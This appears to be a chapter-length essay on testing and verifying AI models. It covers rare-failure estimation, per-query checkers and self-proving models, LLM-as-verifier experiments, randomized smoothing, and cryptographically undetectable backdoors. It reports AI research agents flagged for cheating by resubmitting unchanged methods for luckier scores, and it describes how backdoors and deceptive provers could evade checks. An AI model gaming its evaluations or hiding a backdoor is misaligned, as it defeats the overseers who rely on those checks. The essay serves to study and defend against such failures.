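Training works much better for failures that developers already know how to provoke. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five AI agents, all running the language model Claude Opus 4.8, to do the research. The agents read the literature, proposed and ran training methods, and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. They worked on ten failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Each method had about half an hour on a single processor to train a small open model.

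The agents tried to improve the model's score on three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues computed

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b},$$

the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method closed. If a model improves from 0.6 to 0.8 and the best possible score is 1, the method has closed half the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, so the agents could not succeed by neglecting one of them. A separate check disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

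The strongest evidence comes from tests that the agents could not see. For each of the ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods nearly always did better in Petri too, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that model scored 65% for alignment on the Petri audit, against 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training.

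These results support the claim that training can change behaviour on inputs outside the training set. They provide little evidence about hidden local failures, because every score is an average over inputs that somebody knew to include. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark for a rare or unknown failure, the agents have nothing to improve. They also did not test whether the gains last when developers later train the model extensively for other tasks. Relying on agents to judge their own progress is also risky. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, most often because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of these became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

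Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that even if the agents don't cheat, automated research may contain systematic errors that neither they nor the human reviewers notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that is not safe. The paper focuses on research tasks where success is hard to judge, and fixed benchmarks avoid part of that problem. Developers still have to estimate how rare unseen failures are, and the simplest approach is to run many random tests.

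### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs. If a tester draws $n$ inputs independently at random, the chance that the model passes every test is $(1-p)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs this to be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

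Finding a failure that occurs on one input in a million therefore takes about three million tests. If the model passes all $n$ tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, since a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Three million tests without a failure thus support the claim that the model fails on fewer than one input in a million.

For a service that handles 100 million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means about 100 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one expected failure a day, the developer needs 300 million clean tests, or three days' worth of traffic. In general, limiting the expected number of failures over $N$ queries to one takes about $3N$ clean tests. If even one failure is too many, a 95% chance of no failure in $N$ queries requires $p$ to be below about $0.05/N$, which takes nearly $60N$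 clean tests to show. Random testing can't provide that assurance for a busy service before release, because the testing would be many times larger than the deployment.

The bound also assumes two things. First, a human or automated judge must recognise every failure in the tests. At ten cents per judgement, three million tests cost $300,000, and a judge who misses half the failures doubles the number of tests needed. Second, the test inputs must come from the same distribution as the real ones. If people start using the model differently and dangerous inputs become 1,000 times more common, a failure rate of one in a million becomes one in a thousand. The owner of a backdoor can raise that rate at will.

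After a failed test, the count of clean tests also has to start again with fresh inputs. The developer will naturally train on the failure, which produces a different model, and the inputs that exposed the failure are no longer a fair random sample for testing the new model.

### Estimating a probability too small to sample

When a model passes every test, the observed failure rate is zero whether the true rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, look for ways to tell such rates apart without running billions of tests, a problem they call low probability estimation. Given a model $M$, a precisely defined distribution $D$ of inputs and a yes-or-no property $C$ of outputs, the task is to estimate

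$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

Importance sampling is one way to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. It draws inputs from a different distribution, chosen to make the failure common, and weights each failure to correct for the change. If $P(x)$ is the original probability of an input and $Q(x)$ is its probability under the new distribution, each failure counts as $P(x)/Q(x)$ instead of 1. Suppose that failures make up one input in a million originally and one in ten under the new distribution, and that $P(x)/Q(x)$ is the same for every failure. Each failure then counts as $10^{-5}$. About a tenth of the samples are failures, so the average over all samples is about $10^{-6}$, the correct rate. A few hundred samples are enough, whereas direct testing would need millions.

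Wu and Hilton use gradients to choose the new distribution. The gradients show how changing each token (a word or part of a word) would affect the score of the unwanted output. One version adjusts each position in the text separately. The other takes a random walk through possible texts, changing one token at a time, so it can pick up tokens that matter only in combination. Both versions must find inputs that cause the failure, because otherwise their estimate is zero.

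Activation extrapolation estimates how often a model fails without needing to find a failing input. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its internal numbers, called activations, and fits a probability distribution to them. It then calculates how much of that distribution lies where the model would fail. The better of its two versions splits each activation into two parts and treats them as independent. Suppose the model fails only when both parts are unusually large, and each is that large once in 30,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, both are that large about once in a billion inputs. A sample of 65,536 inputs would probably never have both parts that large at once, but each part would be that large about twice. Pairing every first part with every second part gives more than four billion artificial samples, of which about five would show the failure. If the parts are not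 independent, the estimate can be badly wrong.

Wu and Hilton experimented on small transformers with one, two or four layers. They counted it as a failure when the model ranked a particular token as the most likely next one. They tested eight input distributions, such as random English words and strings of hexadecimal digits, and chose tokens whose true probability of being ranked first was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They established these probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, then gave each method a budget of roughly 65,536 runs.

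They scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by the loss $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate. Importance sampling did best. On the four-layer model, the random walk had an average loss of 1.48, against 2.16 for the better extrapolation method and 2.62 for always guessing the best constant. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or nearly 4 times too low, so even the best method gave only a rough idea of the probability.

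Wu and Hilton nevertheless see more promise in extrapolation, because a model can also be trained to lower the estimate. If the estimated probability of failure depends smoothly on the model's parameters, gradient descent can adjust them to reduce it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failing inputs and training on them, which is adversarial training. Training on an extrapolated estimate might reduce failures that nobody has been able to find. To argue that this is possible, they give the example of a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Estimating how often that output occurs is still easy if the outputs are treated as random.

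They also suggest using such estimates to detect models that behave well only in training. A tester could define a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability, then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on an input from it. For the code-writing models with the 2024 trigger, such a distribution would include prompts with many different dates. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model couldn't meet it by accident.

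The paper does not test the proposal to train against the estimate, and such training could lower the estimate without making the real failure less likely. For example, if the estimate relies on two parts of the activations being independent, the model might lower it by making them depend on each other. A developer would need a separate way to confirm that the true probability had fallen, which she lacks for the rarest failures.

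### A dispute over which estimates are good

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, argue that Wu and Hilton's earlier comparison made some of the methods look better than they are. The loss becomes infinite when an estimate is exactly zero, which happens often with importance sampling on the rarest tokens. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate $x$ with $ax^c + b$, choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$ to fit the true probabilities of other tokens. Nobody would have those probabilities in a real deployment, since the method is supposed to estimate them.

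Parulekar and Liu score the raw estimates instead, with the loss

$$\int_p^q (t - p)(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt,$$

multiplied by a weight that makes errors on common and rare events comparable. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The number $\alpha$ controls which errors cost more. At 1.5, an estimate ten times too high costs about the same as one ten times too low, while larger values punish underestimates more. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's loss.

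They also introduce their own method, which adapts multilevel splitting to activations. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors and measures how close each comes to producing the target token. It keeps the closest 40%, copies them to restore the population, moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the cutoff for that 40%, and repeats. An event with probability $10^{-9}$ becomes a chain of about 23 steps, each with a probability of roughly 0.4. Multiplying the fractions observed at each step gives the estimate.

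The average losses on the four-layer model show how much the scoring matters (lower is better, and only numbers within a column are comparable):

| Method | Earlier loss, after fitting | New loss, $\alpha = 1.5$ | New loss, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Extrapolation from two independent parts | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
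| Multilevel splitting | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling drops from first place to last because the new loss treats its estimates of zero as severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the extrapolation code, which improved its results somewhat. Extrapolation does best when underestimates are penalized more heavily, because its estimates tend to be too high. For a safety audit, overestimating may be the better error, since a false zero could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

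Multilevel splitting's lead under the symmetric loss is less secure than it appears in the table. At a true probability of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four occurrences, so the "true" value has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded tokens with fewer than 20 occurrences, their method no longer consistently beat extrapolation. Their method is also slow, taking about 400 seconds for one estimate on the two-layer model, compared with just over one second for extrapolation.

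A more serious problem is that both activation methods depend on assumptions about inputs far outside the sample. Parulekar and Liu estimated the probabilities of 12 rare tokens on the hexadecimal inputs, using different assumptions about how quickly extreme activations become less likely. With an ordinary bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With their default curve, which allows more extreme values, only one estimate was that low, and with a curve that allows still more, none were. They could tell which assumption worked because they knew the true probabilities. An auditor facing an unknown failure would have to choose an assumption without knowing them, so Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

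All these experiments concern single tokens, random strings and models with at most four layers. Parulekar and Liu also describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to the harms developers worry about. For a fixed query, Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model whose answers are partly random would respond harmfully. They steer the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, then correct for the steering by importance sampling, which takes far fewer samples than direct testing. The estimate applies only to that query, so a developer who wants a failure rate for the whole service still has to decide which queries to measure.

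## The case for checking each query

A student who asks a model one algebra question needs his own answer to be right, whatever the model's failure rate across the whole service. A per-query check addresses that need directly, and it only has to cover the inputs people submit. Similarly, the IRS cannot list every possible tax filing, but it could in principle check each of the limited number it receives in a year.

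Checking answers as they arrive also means that nobody has to predict which inputs will occur or how often, as random testing requires. If Eve sells her secret address changes to twice as many tax evaders, twice as many bad answers reach the check, but each still has to pass it. A check that doesn't depend on how the model works remains valid when Eve updates the model. However, the IRS has to run the check on every filing. It also has to find a check that takes less work than solving the problem from scratch and rarely accepts wrong answers.

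### Checking the result instead of the program

The idea is older than modern machine learning. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) proposed it for ordinary software. A program checker receives an input and the program's output, may run the program on further inputs, and then either accepts the output or reports a bug. It should accept if the program is correct on every input and report a bug if the output at hand is wrong, with a small probability of error allowed in each case. It doesn't have to detect that the program would fail on some other input.

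Suppose a program claims that 8,633 = 89 × 97. Finding the factors of a very large number can take enormous computation, but multiplying them is quick. If the product is right, it doesn't matter whether the program used a correct algorithm, a neural network or a lucky guess. But the checker must test the right statement. It must require factors greater than 1, because 1 × 8,633 also gives the right product. If the user wants prime factors, it must also test whether 89 and 97 are prime. And if the program reports that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself, the checker needs a different test, because there is nothing to multiply.

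In a US National Science Foundation grant abstract listed by Grantome, researchers describe checking as a compromise between verifying a program, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

Some checks use random numbers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) mentions one example, Freivalds' check of a matrix product. To test a claim that $AB = C$ for matrices with $n$ rows and columns, the checker picks a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least one half, so twenty independent repetitions miss an error less than once in a million. With $n = 1{,}000$, standard matrix multiplication takes a billion multiplications, while twenty checks take at most 60 million.

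Some random checks are less effective. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a language model produces a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser checks one of the schedule's $J$ requirements at random, which exposes a conflict, if there is one, with probability at least $1/J$. If there are 50 requirements and the schedule violates one, she has to check 48 of them for a 95% chance of finding the violation, so checking all 50 takes little extra work. Spot-checking an answer can miss a rare fault, just as spot-checking a model can. Freivalds' check avoids this problem because even a single wrong entry in $C$ changes the result for half of all possible choices of $r$.

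### Models that prove their answers

For many tasks, the answer alone doesn't contain enough information for a cheap check, but the model can supply more. Amit and colleagues call a model self-proving if it can convince a fixed verification program $V$ of its answers. The model gives an answer $y$ to an input $x$, then replies to one or more questions from $V$, which accepts or rejects. Somebody writes $V$ by hand for the task and proves two things about it. Completeness means that some honest prover can get every correct answer accepted. In symbols, soundness means that

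$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ for } x \text{ after talking to } P] \le s$$

for every input $x$, every wrong answer $y$ and every prover $P$. This includes a prover that Eve built, even if it has unlimited computing power and a copy of $V$'s code, provided it cannot predict $V$'s random choices.

A model is $\beta$-self-proving if the verifier $V$ accepts its answer with probability at least $\beta$ on an input drawn from a distribution $\mu$. Such a model is also correct with probability at least $\beta - s$ on inputs from $\mu$, where $s$ is the bound on false acceptance. If users start asking different questions, $\beta$ may fall, leaving more of them without a proved answer, but $s$ stays the same.

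Most accepted answers can be wrong even when $s$ is small. Suppose a model answers correctly once in 1,000 queries and always proves its correct answers, while the verifier accepts 1% of wrong ones. In 100,000 queries, 100 right answers and 999 wrong answers pass, so about nine in ten accepted answers are wrong. Three independent runs of the verifier reduce $s$ from 1% to one in a million, so that nearly all accepted answers are right. A user who keeps asking for new answers until one passes also needs a small $s$, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

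Amit and colleagues tested the approach on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. As proof, the model supplies two numbers $z_0$ and $z_1$, here 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both inputs and that

$$z_0 \cdot 212 + z_1 \cdot 159 = 53.$$

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides the left side, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. If a faulty model output 1 as the answer, it would pass the division test. But the left side is a multiple of 53 for any whole numbers the model supplies, so it can never equal 1. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so $s = 0$.

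They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters in three ways. In transcript learning, an honest prover generates correct answers with valid proofs, and the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training makes it more likely to repeat those the verifier accepts. The starting model must already succeed some of the time, or there is nothing to reinforce. Transcript learning with annotations adds intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples. The results come from 1,000 new pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and the last column is the difference between the two before it.

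| Training | Correct | Correct and proved | Correct but not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

Learning to prove answers was much harder than learning to give them. Even with annotations, the verifier rejected about 4% of answers, and roughly two-thirds of the rejected answers were correct. The training run that used verifier feedback took more than a month on one graphics processor, while each run in a set of experiments with annotated transcripts took about 75 minutes.

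Euclid's algorithm easily computes greatest common divisors, so the task doesn't require a neural network. The experiment shows only that a model can learn to produce proofs. In principle, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but the honest prover may need an infeasible amount of time. Each new task also needs its own verifier and, with current methods, its own trained model.

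The training method has had more influence than the experiment. Developers now widely train large language models by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which Amit and colleagues describe as an implementation of their verifier feedback. This training raises the share of correct answers, but the guarantee for a particular answer holds only if the verifier also runs when the user asks the question.

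### How often today's agents can supply a proof

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests ten frontier models on 100 cases in which an agent has to convince a formal verifier. In 36 cases, the agent submits a single certificate. Another 40 require several rounds of questions, and the other 24 use established tools such as Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

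In one of the multi-round problems, the agent claims that two networks of points joined by lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network, relabels its points at random and asks the agent which network it started from. A capable agent can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same, the relabelled copy could have come from either and the agent can only guess. A false claim survives 23 rounds with probability $2^{-23}$, or about one in eight million. Shu and colleagues set this probability as the maximum soundness error for every verifier in the benchmark.

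Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 62 of the 100 cases and GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41.3. On the 40 interactive cases, Sol averaged 21 and Terra 9.3. Every instance had the property the agent was trying to prove, so each failure left a true claim unproved. In eight of the interactive cases, Sol found the right method but failed for another reason, such as mishandling the protocol or its tools. The same happened to Terra in seven.

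These scores don't measure the share of ordinary questions for which an agent could prove its answer. Shu and colleagues kept a case only if at least one weaker model failed it and Sol, given a reference solution, could solve it within ten minutes. They also chose problems that already had formal verifiers. With a tool such as Lean, someone still has to translate the user's question into a formal statement. Zhang and colleagues warn that this statement may not match the original claim, and Lean would still accept a correct proof of it.

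### When another language model does the checking

Nobody can write an exact verifier for whether a paragraph of advice is harmful or whether a program does what a customer asked for in plain English. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies verifiers that learn to make such judgements from labelled examples. In its main illustration, a weaker but trusted model questions a stronger one about a piece of code. Training the verifier to minimise its average error gives a good chance of a correct decision on new code, but the stronger model may still be able to fool it with certain faulty programs. Training it to minimise its worst error would be closer to soundness. In practice, developers can measure the worst error only on the examples they have, so this doesn't give a guarantee for every input.

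A simpler option is to use existing language models without further training. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model, the prover, choose an answer to a multiple-choice question and break its argument into three to five claims. A second model, the verifier, could accept the argument, reject it or challenge the weakest claim. In the standard set-up, the prover was rejected automatically if it had not convinced the verifier after 12 turns. An answer counted as accepted only if the prover had never changed it.

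The questions came from two sets. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam is much harder and covers expert knowledge in many fields.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Share accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
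| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, the verifier's acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right. On the harder exam, Sedoc and colleagues describe its verdicts as falling to near chance, which fits the Opus and Sonnet pair. With Sonnet and Haiku, the accepted answers were wrong more often than the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. The strongest pair did much better than chance, but 41% of its accepted answers were still wrong. Stronger models may give reliable verdicts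 on harder questions, but a user has no obvious way of knowing when a question is too hard for the verifier.

Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a narrowing gap in accuracy between accepted and other answers can show users that the verifier is unreliable on their questions, even without the correct answers. But calculating that gap requires knowing which answers were right. An operator can measure it on old questions and assume that new ones are similar, but that means relying on averages, which per-query checks were supposed to avoid.

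The case for using a second model also depends on how it compares with signals that are simpler or need less compute. When Sonnet 4.6 answered each GPQA question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. This is better than the 84.2% from Haiku's verdicts, but it takes eight model calls instead of about three. The two methods caught different errors. Of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight attempts agreed, the exchange with Haiku did not accept eight.

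These experiments assume that the prover honestly defends its best answer. A model with a backdoor might instead produce whatever argument the verifier finds most convincing. Zhang and colleagues note that language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. They accept a model-based check as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often it passes a false claim, whatever the prover does. In two stress tests, they told the prover to defend wrong answers, and the verifier rejected most of them, but two tests with particular prompts don't establish such a limit. The classifiers that many companies use to screen queries to deployed language models also lack a known limit.

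### Randomized smoothing

Even where no program can recognise a right answer, one can sometimes certify that the model's answer to a particular input is robust. The verification tools from the annual contest can do this for one image at a time, but they analyse the network's internal calculations and often run out of time. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that only requires running the model many times, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's size or design.

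The method adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number in the input, runs the model on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The answer is the class the model returns most often. This procedure defines a new, smoothed model, and the certificate applies to that model, not the original one.

Suppose there are two classes and the original model returns the more common one with probability $p$ under noise. Then the smoothed model gives the same answer for every input within a distance

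$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the one at hand. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution: $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of the bell curve lies. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33, so $R$ is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the case where the border between the two classes is flat. If the input is a distance $t$ from the border, the noise leaves it on the same side with probability $\Phi(t/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to $p$ gives $t = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. If an attacker moves the input a distance $d$ straight towards the border, the probability becomes $\Phi((t-d)/\sigma)$. This stays above one half, so the class stays in the majority, as long as $d$ is less than $t$. Cohen and his co-authors prove that a flat border is the worst case, because for any other border with the same $p$,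 the attacker has to move the input at least as far. With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the probability $q$ of the runner-up and equals $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right)$.

The method estimates a lower bound on $p$ from samples, since the exact value is unknown. In the original experiments, Cohen and his co-authors used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that the bound was wrong. If all 100,000 runs return the same class, the lower bound is about 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. Larger radii need more noise or more samples, and more noise makes the smoothed model less accurate.

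Distance here means the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values. For a 224 × 224 colour photo with values from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 would allow every value to change by about three-quarters of a brightness step on the usual 0 to 255 scale, or a few pixels to change much more. Such changes can fool an ordinary classifier, but the certificate, like the exact proofs for images, doesn't cover rain or fog.

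On ImageNet, a standard set of photos in 1,000 categories, Cohen and his co-authors certified 49% of test images as both correctly classified and robust to any change within a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using an image-generation model to remove the noise before classification. Smoothing can certify the predictions of networks far too large for exact verification, but only against small changes.

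Randomized smoothing is harder to apply to text. Researchers have adapted it by randomly deleting or masking words, but the resulting certificates cover a limited number of changed words, and a paraphrase can change nearly every word of a request while keeping its meaning. For any kind of input, a stable answer can still be wrong, and an attacker who expects the noise can plant a backdoor that survives it.

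### Properties that no single answer reveals

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 40% of equally qualified applicants from another. This violates group fairness, but no single refusal proves it, because a fair model would also refuse some people from both groups. A statement of the form $\varphi(x, f(x))$ involves only one input and one answer, so it cannot express a difference between two approval rates.

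Other properties concern pairs of answers. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models*, by Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, gives the example of a loan model that should not refuse an applicant because her salary went up. Testing this takes at least two runs, say with a salary of 50,000 and then 55,000. Computer scientists call a requirement that compares several runs a hyperproperty, and a $k$-safety property if $k$ runs are enough to expose a violation. For models that involve chance, $k$ can be larger. In another example from the paper, a program attempts ten spacecraft landings from each of two starting heights, and it should succeed at least as often from the easier one.

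Isychev and colleagues built their tool, LaZ, to test models in bulk, but an operator can make the same comparisons when a query arrives. If the model refuses a loan to an applicant with a salary of 50,000, the operator can rerun the query with lower salaries, and an approval would expose the inconsistency. In the tax example, the IRS could resubmit each approved return under a different name. If Eve's whitelist relied only on names, the model would then flag a fraudulent return from a man on the list.

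The extra runs cost money, but some are unnecessary. If the requirement is that anyone approved at 50,000 must also be approved at 55,000, a refusal at 50,000 satisfies it, so there is no need for the second run. In the spacecraft example, suppose the program has won six games from the harder start and two from the easier one, with only three easier games left. It can win at most five from the easier start, so the test has already failed and can stop. LaZ identifies these unnecessary runs automatically. On five kinds of models, it found as many bugs as the earlier tool it extends, with a median speed-up of 33%.

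A comparison covers only the changes somebody tries. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses a certificate to cover a whole set of similar people at once. With each decision, the lender provides a distance $\varepsilon$ and a proof that the model would give the same answer to anyone whose ordinary features, such as income, are within $\varepsilon$ of the applicant's, regardless of sensitive features such as sex or age. The proof is cryptographic and zero-knowledge, so the applicant can check it without learning the model's weights. A woman whose application fails can therefore confirm that a man with the same finances would also have been refused, even if no such man applied.

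This makes one kind of fairness checkable on a single query, but it doesn't establish group fairness. Suppose the lender approves everyone in some districts and refuses everyone in the rest, and that 60% of one ethnic group and 40% of the other live in the favoured districts. Changing only an applicant's ethnicity never changes the decision, so each applicant can receive a valid certificate as long as $\varepsilon$ is too small to reach another district. The two groups' approval rates still differ by 20 percentage points.

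The lender has to keep records across queries to detect that gap. With 100 independent decisions for each group, the observed difference has a standard error of about seven points, so a 20-point gap would usually be detectable. By then the model has decided 200 applications. Detecting a two-point gap with the same confidence would take roughly 100 times as many decisions.

Harm can also build up over many requests. Someone planning a fraud might ask a language model for a polite payment reminder, then for the usual layout of a supplier's invoice, then for a list of firms that use that supplier. Each answer would be acceptable for nearly everyone who asks, and a check strict enough to block these requests individually would also block many honest users. The operator can instead run the check on the user's whole history of requests. This may reveal the plan, but it requires storing the history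 and fails if the user spreads the requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

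## Whether a hidden failure can be found without the input that sets it off

Suppose the IRS suspects that Eve's model contains a backdoor but has never seen a filing that triggers it. It can run the model on any filing and may also have the model's weights. Random tests will probably miss a rare trigger, and a verifier may run out of time before finding one. For some models, even better methods can't solve this problem if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

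### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues give the proof in a 2022 paper. They compare models from an honest training procedure with models from a second procedure, which plants a backdoor and gives the attacker a secret key to it. With the key, she can slightly change any input to get whatever answer she wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two kinds of model apart noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible input.

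The result has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see. In the black-box version, she can only submit inputs and read the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that is undetectable in this setting, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Without the key, the tester cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, so the two models have practically the same accuracy. Even if she caught some of Eve's clients and saw triggered versions of many inputs, she could not produce one for a new input.

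In the white-box version, the tester also sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proof for this version covers only two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features: it passes the input through a fixed set of randomly chosen wave functions and trains a simple classifier on the results. The proof for this model assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other model is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer of random weights. Its proof assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden among many randomly connected ones.

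If the IRS only rents access to Eve's model, the black-box result applies to any model design. If the IRS has the weights, that result no longer guarantees that the backdoor stays hidden, because inspecting the weights might expose it. The white-box result doesn't apply to deep networks either, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether anyone could hide a backdoor in one from a tester with full access.

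Undetectable backdoors would also limit what verifiers can do. Suppose a future training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and an attacker had a white-box undetectable backdoor for it. The attacker could then make classifiers whose answer flips with a small change to any input, and no efficient test could tell them from the robust ones. A sound verifier that quickly proved the robust classifiers robust would be such a test, because it could never prove a backdoored one robust. So no such verifier could exist. The tools in the annual verification contest are consistent with this limit because they can take exponential time or return "unknown".

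### A game in which the defender sees the suspect input

All of this concerns a tester who has to judge the model without a triggering input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether the defender's task becomes easier when he has the input as well. In the tax example, a filing has arrived and the IRS must decide whether it triggers a backdoor, which makes this a per-query check. They describe the problem as a game:

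1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and a clean model $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that answer yes or no.
2. A random draw from $D$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but may disagree with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$.
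4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. He gets a full description of the model and can draw random inputs together with the model's answers. He then has to accept or reject.

The defender wins by accepting a clean pair or rejecting a backdoored one. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if a single method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

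The order of the first three steps is crucial. Take a class of models that each flag exactly one of 100 million filers, and suppose Eve could see the trigger, say Bob's filing, before choosing either model. She could choose an $f$ that flags Bob and an $f^*$ that flags another randomly chosen person. Whichever pair the IRS received, it would see a model that flags one random person and a filing that almost certainly came from someone else, so no method could help it identify the pair better than a coin flip. Eve would in effect have removed a backdoor from $f$ instead of adding one.

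If Eve must commit to $f$ first, she might choose a model that flags Alice. The random draw then picks Bob. The backdoored model must differ from $f$ on Bob, so it has to flag him. The IRS can reject whenever the model flags the filer who was drawn, and it will almost always be right.

The rule that Eve can't pick the trigger fits a service in which she has an honest model and must then add whichever client turns up, but not a whitelist of friends she picked in advance. If she could pick the trigger as well as both models, defence would be impossible in general, because she could look for two models that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ as the trigger.

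### How often the defender can win

The answer depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$ of the class, which measures how flexible its models are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which models in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, suppose each model flags a tax return if the income is below some cutoff. Any single return can be flagged or not, depending on the cutoff. But if two returns have different incomes, no cutoff flags the one with the higher income without also flagging the other, so $d = 1$.

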